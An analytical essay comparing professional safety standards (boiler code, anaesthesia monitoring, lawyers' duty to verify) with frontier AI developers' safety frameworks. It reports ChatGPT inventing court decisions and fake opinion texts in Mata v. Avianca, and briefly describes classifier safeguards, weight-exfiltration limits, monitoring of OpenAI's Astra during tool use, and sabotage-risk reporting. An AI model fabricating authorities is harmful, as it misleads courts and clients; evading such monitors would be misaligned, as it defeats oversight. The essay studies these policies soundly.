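Most standards for AI name a responsible person but include little about that person's working conditions. The Federation of State Medical Boards sets no limit on how many AI outputs a doctor may review in a day. The American College of Physicians warns against rushing doctors but doesn't give a number either. North Carolina's engineering board asks for records of checks, which at least let an investigator see whether a check took place.

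Standards address competence better than the other conditions, usually by requiring a licence. A licence excludes people who never had the skill, but it doesn't show whether a doctor has lost it, or whether they notice errors in AI drafts late in the day. The Joint Commission's interviews with staff reveal a little more, but people are poor judges of how often they miss errors.

The EU's AI Act covers more of the conditions. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suppliers must design the systems so that those people can stay aware of automation bias and disregard the output. The Act's one numerical requirement is that two competent people generally have to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, before anyone acts on it. The other details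 depend on the European standard on human oversight, which is unfinished.

Regulators have set limits and tests for human checkers before. Since long before modern AI, American federal laboratory rules have limited each person to examining 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours. The rules also require these examiners to take a yearly test on slides with known answers. Their work is much like reviewing AI reports because it involves looking for rare abnormalities among many normal samples.

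A hospital could do the same for AI by planting 20 known errors among a month's draft reports and, before the reports reached a doctor or patient, removing any that the checker missed. If the pass mark were 15, a checker who catches 90% of errors would pass about 99% of the time, and one who catches 40% would almost never pass. The test would also give checkers the feedback they lack. But testing takes staff time, and a hospital that found its checkers caught 40% of errors would have created evidence against itself in the next malpractice suit, so few hospitals are likely to volunteer.

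## What has made professional safety standards bind?

Few hospitals will volunteer for a test that could embarrass them, but professions have sometimes written strict rules for themselves and followed them. American engineers did this for steam boilers in 1915, and anaesthetists did it for monitoring patients in the 1980s. The best evidence on AI so far comes from law, where judges have fined or disciplined well over a hundred lawyers for citing court decisions that a chatbot had invented.

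### The boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and levelled the building. The explosion killed 58 people and injured 117, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded in the United States between 1880 and 1890. Inspections were haphazard, and operators regularly turned up the pressure.

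Massachusetts responded with a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. The rules limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch and covered details such as plugs and rivets, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. If every state had written its own version, manufacturers would have had to build a different boiler for each.

That gave boilermakers a commercial reason to want a single national code. Edward Meier, who proposed one in 1911, was president of both the engineering society ASME and a boiler company. John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee, and manufacturers, boiler users and government agencies took part, according to ASME. Some manufacturers and railway managers opposed regulation, but the society published the 114-page first edition in 1915.

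The code was specific enough for an inspector to check with a ruler and a pressure gauge. A boilermaker had to calculate the highest safe pressure for a cylindrical shell as

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

where S is the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the riveted seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the inside radius, and F a safety factor of at least 5 for new boilers. Suppose the steel can bear 55,000 pounds per square inch, the plate is half an inch thick, the seam is 80% as strong as the plate, and the radius is 36 inches. The limit is then 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (36 × 5), or about 122 pounds per square inch. If the gauge read 150, nobody had to debate what a prudent owner would have done.

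ASME had no power to make anyone follow the code, but most American states and Canadian provinces eventually wrote it into law. Insurers also had a reason to enforce it, because they paid for the damage when boilers exploded. Since the 1860s, one specialist insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, had been inspecting the boilers it covered. Under the system that developed around the code, an authorised inspector, often an insurer's employee, examined each boiler during construction, and the maker could stamp it only if it passed. In a state that had adopted the code, a factory generally could not install a new boiler without the stamp.

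Explosions became rare over the following decades, even though steam pressures rose. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the code. Steel improved, and welds replaced rivets. Many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors powered by central stations, so fewer people worked near a boiler. Deaths from locomotive boilers also fell sharply after a federal inspection law of 1911, although the first edition of ASME's code covered only stationary boilers. This suggests that regular inspection mattered at least as much as the text of any one code. The best test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those in states that adopted it late, but there seems to be no well-known study of this kind.

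The effect on manufacturers is much clearer, since they had to build to the code or lose customers in every state that adopted it. The involvement of a boiler company's president did not weaken the code, probably because responsible manufacturers gained from a rule that kept out cheap, dangerous competitors. The desire to keep out competitors can lead to abuse, as it did when a dominant firm used the code against Hydrolevel.

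### Monitoring patients under anaesthetic

Patients under general anaesthetic often cannot breathe without help. If the breathing tube slips into the gullet or comes off the machine, lack of oxygen can damage the brain within minutes. Until the 1960s anaesthetists watched for trouble with a blood pressure cuff, a heart monitor and a stethoscope. Many new monitoring devices appeared over the next two decades, but doctors used them very unevenly, as Islam and Auerbach explain in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*.

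Harvard's teaching hospitals owned the company that insured them against malpractice claims, so they paid for anaesthetic accidents with their own money. The insurer began asking whether such accidents were preventable, which led a risk management committee in Harvard's anaesthesia department to write the rules, according to Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*. An insurer can also see from its files on past claims which accidents keep happening.

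The rules took effect at nine hospitals in 1985 and appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* the next year. Anaesthetists had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, unless this was clinically impractical, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??*. The committee had expected its colleagues to resist mandatory rules, but they did not. The abstract of *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) calls the rules affordable in all settings and states the hope that they would help slow the rapid growth in malpractice costs.

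The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar standards in October 1986. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, calls them the first detailed, minute-to-minute requirements for everyday practice in modern health care. The society's committee only "encouraged" the pulse oximeter, a device that continuously measures oxygen in the blood, because it did not want to require something many hospitals could not yet get. APSF recounts that the society made oximeters compulsory in 1989, when they were much more common. Waiting made the rule easy to follow, but it also meant the standard partly ratified a change already happening.

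A department head could enforce the rules directly. Anaesthetists also write their readings on a chart, so if a patient was injured, a lawyer or insurer could look for a 20-minute gap in the readings. American anaesthetists adopted the standards almost universally, and Islam and Auerbach describe them as the standard of care.

The effect on deaths is harder to establish. John Eichhorn, the lead author of the *JAMA* paper, published a comparison in 1989 that covered relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals:

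| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Patients anaesthetised | 757,000 | 244,000 |
| Major accidents due to anaesthesia | 10 | 1 |
| Deaths from those accidents | 5 | 0 |

The accident rate fell by about two-thirds, but that figure is based on very few accidents. At the old rate, one would expect about three accidents among the 244,000 later patients, and there would be one or none by chance about one time in six.

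National figures show a larger improvement, but experts disagree about them. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, estimated that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from 2 per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 to 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse disputed this in 2002 and found a rate of about 1 per 13,000 in his own data. Much of the disagreement comes from which deaths each study counts. A study that counts only healthy patients killed by anaesthesia alone will give a much lower rate than one that includes very sick patients whose anaesthetic contributed to their deaths.

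The evidence from malpractice claims is also mixed. In 2006 Frederick Cheney and colleagues reported that, among 6,894 American claims against anaesthetists, the share involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in 1975 to 27% in 2000. But the decline began a decade before the standards and did not speed up when oximeters became common. Better training, safer drugs and better-designed anaesthetic machines could all have contributed.

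The best direct test was a 1993 trial by Jakob Møller and colleagues, which randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. Anaesthetists with oximeters detected low oxygen 19 times as often, but 10% of their patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others. The trial was too small to show whether oximeters prevented deaths, because at a rate of one death per 10,000 patients it would have had only about two. Nobody has shown that monitoring caused most of the improvement, though earlier warnings plausibly save some lives.

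### Lawyers and invented cases

The first prominent AI scandal in the courts arose in *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger's injury case. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief in New York citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers handed in texts that ChatGPT had also written.

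In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, which is not specific to AI. Lawyers who sign a filing certify under the rule that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their position. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes Castel as writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He also found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had misled the court.

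The American Bar Association, the country's largest voluntary association of lawyers, gave its advice 13 months later. Its Standing Committee on Ethics and Professional Responsibility issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024 (Muchman, 2024). Most of the committee's members are practising lawyers, legal academics or people who work in lawyer regulation. Its opinions interpret the association's model rules of conduct. Most states have adopted those rules in some form, but the opinions do not bind courts or state bars.

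Opinion 512 applies existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, to generative AI. Law firm managers must set clear policies on its use. But the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. This is sensible for a tool with many uses, but it leaves lawyers a lot of discretion. The older duty is firmer on citations, because whether a case exists is a matter of fact.

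Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The American entries grew quickly after *Mata*. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives the totals, and Vaquill counted the entries that involved a lawyer:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
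|---|---|---|---|---|
| All American cases | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 by late July |
| Cases involving a lawyer | 4 | 14 | 207 | 361 by mid-October |

Most of the others involved people who represented themselves. Opinion 512 does not apply to them, although Rule 11 does, and judges often only warn them.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn points out that dozens of the lawyers' cases came after the bar association's opinion. She examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms are very common, so this does not prove that their lawyers are more careless. But a lawyer who works alone has no colleague to check a brief and little time to check it alone.

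### Penalties

By Vaquill's count, the median amount was $3,000 in American cases where a lawyer had to pay. Only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than a dollar, and 116 record a professional sanction. Many of the rest are warnings or orders to explain what happened.

The largest sanction, about $110,000 including the other side's legal fees, came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs contained fake citations and quotations. The lawyers deleted some of the fake cases but kept the legal arguments those cases were meant to support, which the judge regarded as a cover-up. He also dismissed the client's claims. According to the ABA Journal, he called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". The plaintiffs have appealed, and in June 2026 one lawyer still owed $15,500, according to Vaquill.

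Courts have also suspended some lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended a lawyer for six months over a brief with invented material and false statements about how he had used AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals then suspended him from the immigration courts for the same period (Mullane, 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney*). In November the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely, partly because she had been dishonest about four cases invented by AI. She had also neglected clients and owed more than $647,000 in judgments (Court News Ohio, 2026, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*).

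These cases meet the test for a constraint on deployment because courts punished particular uses of AI for breaking a professional standard. It is less clear whether the punishments changed what other lawyers do.

### Is the problem shrinking?

By late November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings worldwide. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

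The real decline is probably smaller, because many decisions reach the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it contained 712 cases in late December 2025. The figures from November 2026 imply that about 940 cases date from 2025 or earlier, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after the year ended. The count for the third quarter of 2026 would need to rise by only 16% to match the current figure for the second quarter. The fourth quarter's drop is harder to explain by delay alone, but that quarter's count is the least complete.

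Errors per AI-assisted filing have probably fallen faster, because many more people now use AI to write court documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. This estimate is uncertain, since one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

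All these counts leave out mistakes that nobody caught, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) stresses. A judge can spot an invented case in seconds but has to read a real one to see that a brief misrepresents it. If AI systems now invent fewer cases but still misread real ones, the database will overstate the improvement.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline in cases. The timing supports him, because the number of cases kept rising for more than two years after judges began punishing lawyers in 2023.

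### Punishment and prevention

Simple arithmetic shows why the fines may not deter much. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that checking every citation takes an hour that a lawyer could bill at $300. An unchecked brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case, and someone notices half the time. With a $3,000 fine, the expected penalty for skipping the check is

0.02 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $30

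If one detected case in five also led to a suspension that cost the lawyer $100,000 in lost work, the expected penalty would rise by $200, to $230. A lawyer who cared only about money would still skip the check. Most lawyers also care about their clients and their reputations, and without any penalties lawyers might have cited many more invented cases. But doubling the typical fine would add only $30 to the expected penalty.

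Making the check cheaper changes the calculation much more. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. If such a tool cut the hour of checking to two minutes, the check would cost the lawyer $10, less than the $30 expected fine. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require anyone filing a document to verify that the authorities in it exist and are accurately cited. But people can sign a statement that they have checked without doing so. A court could instead run every filing through a citation checker on arrival and return any that cites a case the checker can't find. That would stop invented cases before they wasted a judge's time, although a clerk would have to handle false alarms caused by typos and very recent decisions.

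### Why the rules worked differently

| | Boiler code | Anaesthesia monitoring | Lawyers' duty to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is a violation? | An inspector can measure it, and a missing stamp is obvious | The chart shows gaps, if someone reads it and the anaesthetist filled it in honestly | An invented case is easy to find; a misreading of a real case is not |
| Who can punish it? | State inspectors and insurers | Hospitals, insurers, licensing boards and courts | Judges and state disciplinary authorities |
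| Is the rule specific? | Yes, with formulas and limits | Yes, with intervals in minutes | A cited case must exist, but Opinion 512 sets no fixed method of checking |
| Who pays for failure? | Injured workers, the owner and the insurer | The patient, then the hospital's insurer | The client, the opponent and the court, then sometimes the lawyer |

Making errors visible helps, but it was not enough in the lawyers' case. Litigation is unusually good at detecting errors because the other side gains by finding them. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). But errors were usually detected only after the lawyer had filed the brief. By contrast, a boiler inspector could refuse the stamp before the factory lit the fire, and an anaesthetist's reading could reveal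 a loose tube in time to reconnect it.

The number of people who have to comply also matters. A state could reach every new boiler through a limited number of manufacturers, and Harvard could reach its anaesthetists through nine hospitals. By contrast, the United States has more than a million lawyers, and people can also file lawsuits without a lawyer.

Specific rules are easier to enforce, but someone has to know what to specify. Engineers had decades of explosions to learn from, and Harvard's committee knew it was looking for failures of breathing and circulation. Even then, people can follow a specific rule without serving its purpose. An anaesthetist could record a normal blood pressure every five minutes without looking at the patient, and a lawyer could confirm that every cited case exists without reading any of them.

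Insurers probably explain much of the difference. Boiler insurers and Harvard's insurer faced large losses, could see which mistakes caused them, and had enough power over their customers or owners to ask for changes. A lawyer who files an invented citation is typically fined a few thousand dollars, and malpractice policies commonly exclude fines, so the insurer may lose nothing. The insurer would have a stronger reason to require citation checks if clients who lost their cases because of fake citations regularly sued their lawyers and won.

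## Have safety standards changed what frontier developers release?

Frontier developers don't normally need outside approval to release a model. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides whether its models meet it. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted models and cited their frameworks as the reason. Such a restriction counts as a constraint on deployment if outsiders can check it and the company would otherwise have released the model unrestricted.

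### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models had ASL-2 protections, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed it. The policy required ASL-3 once the company could no longer establish that a model was well below the danger threshold, and allowed the company to adopt it sooner.

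Under ASL-3, separate programs called classifiers scan users' requests and the model's answers, and block help with the long series of steps needed to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They are not meant to block single facts, such as sarin's chemical formula. Outsiders can test this restriction by trying to get past it, and Anthropic pays people who succeed.

ASL-3 also covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without safeguards. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure systems. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief sending out 125 megabytes a second would have them in about four and a half hours. At 5 megabytes a second, the theft would take more than four days, giving staff much longer to notice.

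The framework probably caused these changes. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of the policy, the company published its plans for real-time classifiers and tighter control of the model weights in October 2024, seven months before it needed these safeguards. Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers. The company has an interest in praising its own policy, but the classifiers use computing power and sometimes block paying customers' legitimate questions, so profit alone doesn't explain them well.

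Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before it released Opus 4, it amended the policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal the model weights, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it several months before the release.

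OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for users. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that this was the company's first High rating in the category. The agent answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Ten questions are too few to settle much, so OpenAI was right to be cautious. The precaution then became routine, and in August 2026 OpenAI was still applying High safeguards to its new GPT-5.6 models, by then for cybersecurity too.

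Both companies might have added some filters even without a framework, because a chatbot that helped a terrorist would bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The frameworks more plausibly affected how strong the safeguards were and how early the companies built them.

### The limited release of Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more severely, but not because of its framework. The model could, on its own, find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. The decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in Anthropic's report on the model. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the policy had dropped its references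 to cyber operations in the version adopted that February.

The software developer Simon Willison, who did not get access, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams a head start, though a limited release can also attract publicity and save scarce computing power. Anthropic's later releases support the security explanation. It offered its next model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5, for trusted partners, has some of those safeguards lifted. If Anthropic had only wanted to save computing power, it would have had little reason to sell the same model to everyone with its hacking capabilities blocked.

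Anthropic still limits the newest version of Mythos to vetted organisations, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same page reports that Mythos 5 was unavailable for a time, and that Anthropic restored it for some American organisations after the government lifted export controls. The export controls took a released model away from its users, which no developer's framework seems to have done.

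### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

The hardest test of a safety framework so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The company would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

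On 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

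OpenAI also began to monitor Astra whenever it used tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

By 1 September OpenAI had judged Astra to be Critical and decided to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first. Two days later, four weeks after the first warning, it released the model with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

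The framework's effect is hard to separate from that of the July attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI named both as reasons for slowing down, but the attack alone might have caused much of the delay. Immediately after the attack, before OpenAI had any finding about Astra, it stopped some models from running code, and California's attorney general was investigating. The extra monitoring of Astra is better evidence of the framework's effect, because OpenAI introduced it in response to the possible Critical rating.

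OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra where it met the new security requirements. This may have complied with the framework, which required the company to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards and let it write the specification itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, had already criticized OpenAI for not working out how to respond to Critical models. Outsiders therefore had no earlier standard for judging the safeguards it chose.

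Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising its safety rules because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover safeguards during training as well as release, which could make it stricter. But a company with a finished model waiting for release has a strong incentive to write rules that the model can pass.

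Who applies the rules is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Restraint without a shared standard

The Chinese developer Moonshot limited a model's hacking ability, apparently without relying on any shared standard. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%.

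Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and users can fairly easily strip refusals out of a downloaded model, so removing the material made more sense than training the model to refuse. But the removal reduced the model's gain over its predecessor by only 9.5 of 57.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot had no threshold to meet, so it did not have to show that a model scoring 81% was safe to publish.

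The case also slightly weakens the evidence that frameworks change what developers release. If Moonshot chose to restrict a model without having a framework, Anthropic and OpenAI might have done some of what they did without one too.

### Missing and late safety reports

Developers have also released models before publishing the safety documents they had promised. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August.

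OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Exempting minor models is sensible, but readers have to trust the company's judgement of which models are minor, because the evidence would have been in the missing report.

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of risks when it releases a significantly more capable model. It published one for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but some partners seem to have used the model well before then. Whether the discussion was late depends on whether giving a model to a few partners counts as a release. Anthropic decides that question itself, since it interprets its own policy.

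In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. The second failure matters more because a model that cannot work through a problem may seem less dangerous than it is. Anthropic judged that neither failure had put safety at much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

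### Rules that changed as models improved

Anthropic has published every version of its policy, so outsiders can compare them. The table gives five changes.

| Subject and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time between full tests, October 2024 | Three months | Six months |
| Theft by insiders, May 2025 | ASL-3 excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | ASL-3 excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
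| Dangerous models, February 2026 | A commitment "not to train or deploy" them without adequate safeguards | On the strictest safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Automated AI research, February 2026 | Threshold: replacing an "entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Threshold: compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Outside review, April 2026 | Required only in certain circumstances | A trust that helps to oversee the company can also request a review and must approve the reviewers |

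The third change attracted the most criticism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) implied that the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. TheZvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

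Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. They argue that a company that has promised to pause may be tempted to decide that its model is just below the threshold, and that it is better to admit a promise is unrealistic than to leave it in place and not follow it. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use. But Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic largely grades its own work and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to promise less.

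They argue persuasively for honesty, but they concede that the old promise would probably not have stopped a release. The public can learn from the new reports that a risk is too high, but the company can still go ahead.

Anthropic changed its policy on automated AI research just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached the policy's threshold. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that such judgements were becoming more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold, along with the duty to make a detailed safety case once a model crossed it. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it was not required to.

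Anthropic narrowed the replacement threshold in July. The narrower threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before, not just twice as fast as human researchers would manage alone. Suppose AI systems used to improve ninefold in a year, measured by the computing power that would produce the same gain. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If human researchers were running out of ideas and would manage only a threefold improvement alone, AI tools that kept progress at ninefold would have doubled the rate (3 × 3 = 9), but this would not cross the threshold because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, not steady progress. This makes the threshold less useful for judging how much of the research AI is doing.

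### When competitors are less careful

Some frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund explain that the second version widened the exception to apply whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, but it requires OpenAI to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

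The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if a criminal can use another company's model, which assumes that the models are equally useful. If the rival's model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time and the careful company's would succeed 60% of the time, removing the safeguards would triple a criminal's chance of success. Each company may also judge its rivals harshly when it wants to release something.

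Under its current policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model to make it safer if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will also delay its own until it can match them. Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, and it promises to consider doing so.

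The second condition will be hard to meet. If Anthropic had three such competitors and were 80% sure of each one's safety case, it would be only about 51% sure of all three, assuming the judgements were independent. One secretive competitor could be enough to prevent the commitment from applying. Besides informing outsiders, better public evidence about safety could therefore bring the commitment to wait into effect.

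### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's eight commitments on subjects such as outside testing and protecting model weights. The researchers turned each commitment into specific criteria and searched for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half.

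The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. These scores are better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how safe they are. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but a company may have good security it does not describe. A company can also describe safeguards that work badly.

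The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on expert judgement. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire, and independent experts graded them in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar catastrophe.

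The grades reflect what the experts think companies should do and whether companies keep their promises. A company that fulfilled its few promises could score worse than one that promised a lot and did half of it. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, though it publishes its evidence so that others can check the grades. This edition predates Anthropic's rewritten policy and the release of Astra.

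Neither project was designed to find out whether a developer's promise had changed what it released. A researcher would need to compare the launch plan from before the safety tests with what the company eventually released. Developers do not normally publish such plans, but the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 may be able to ask for them.
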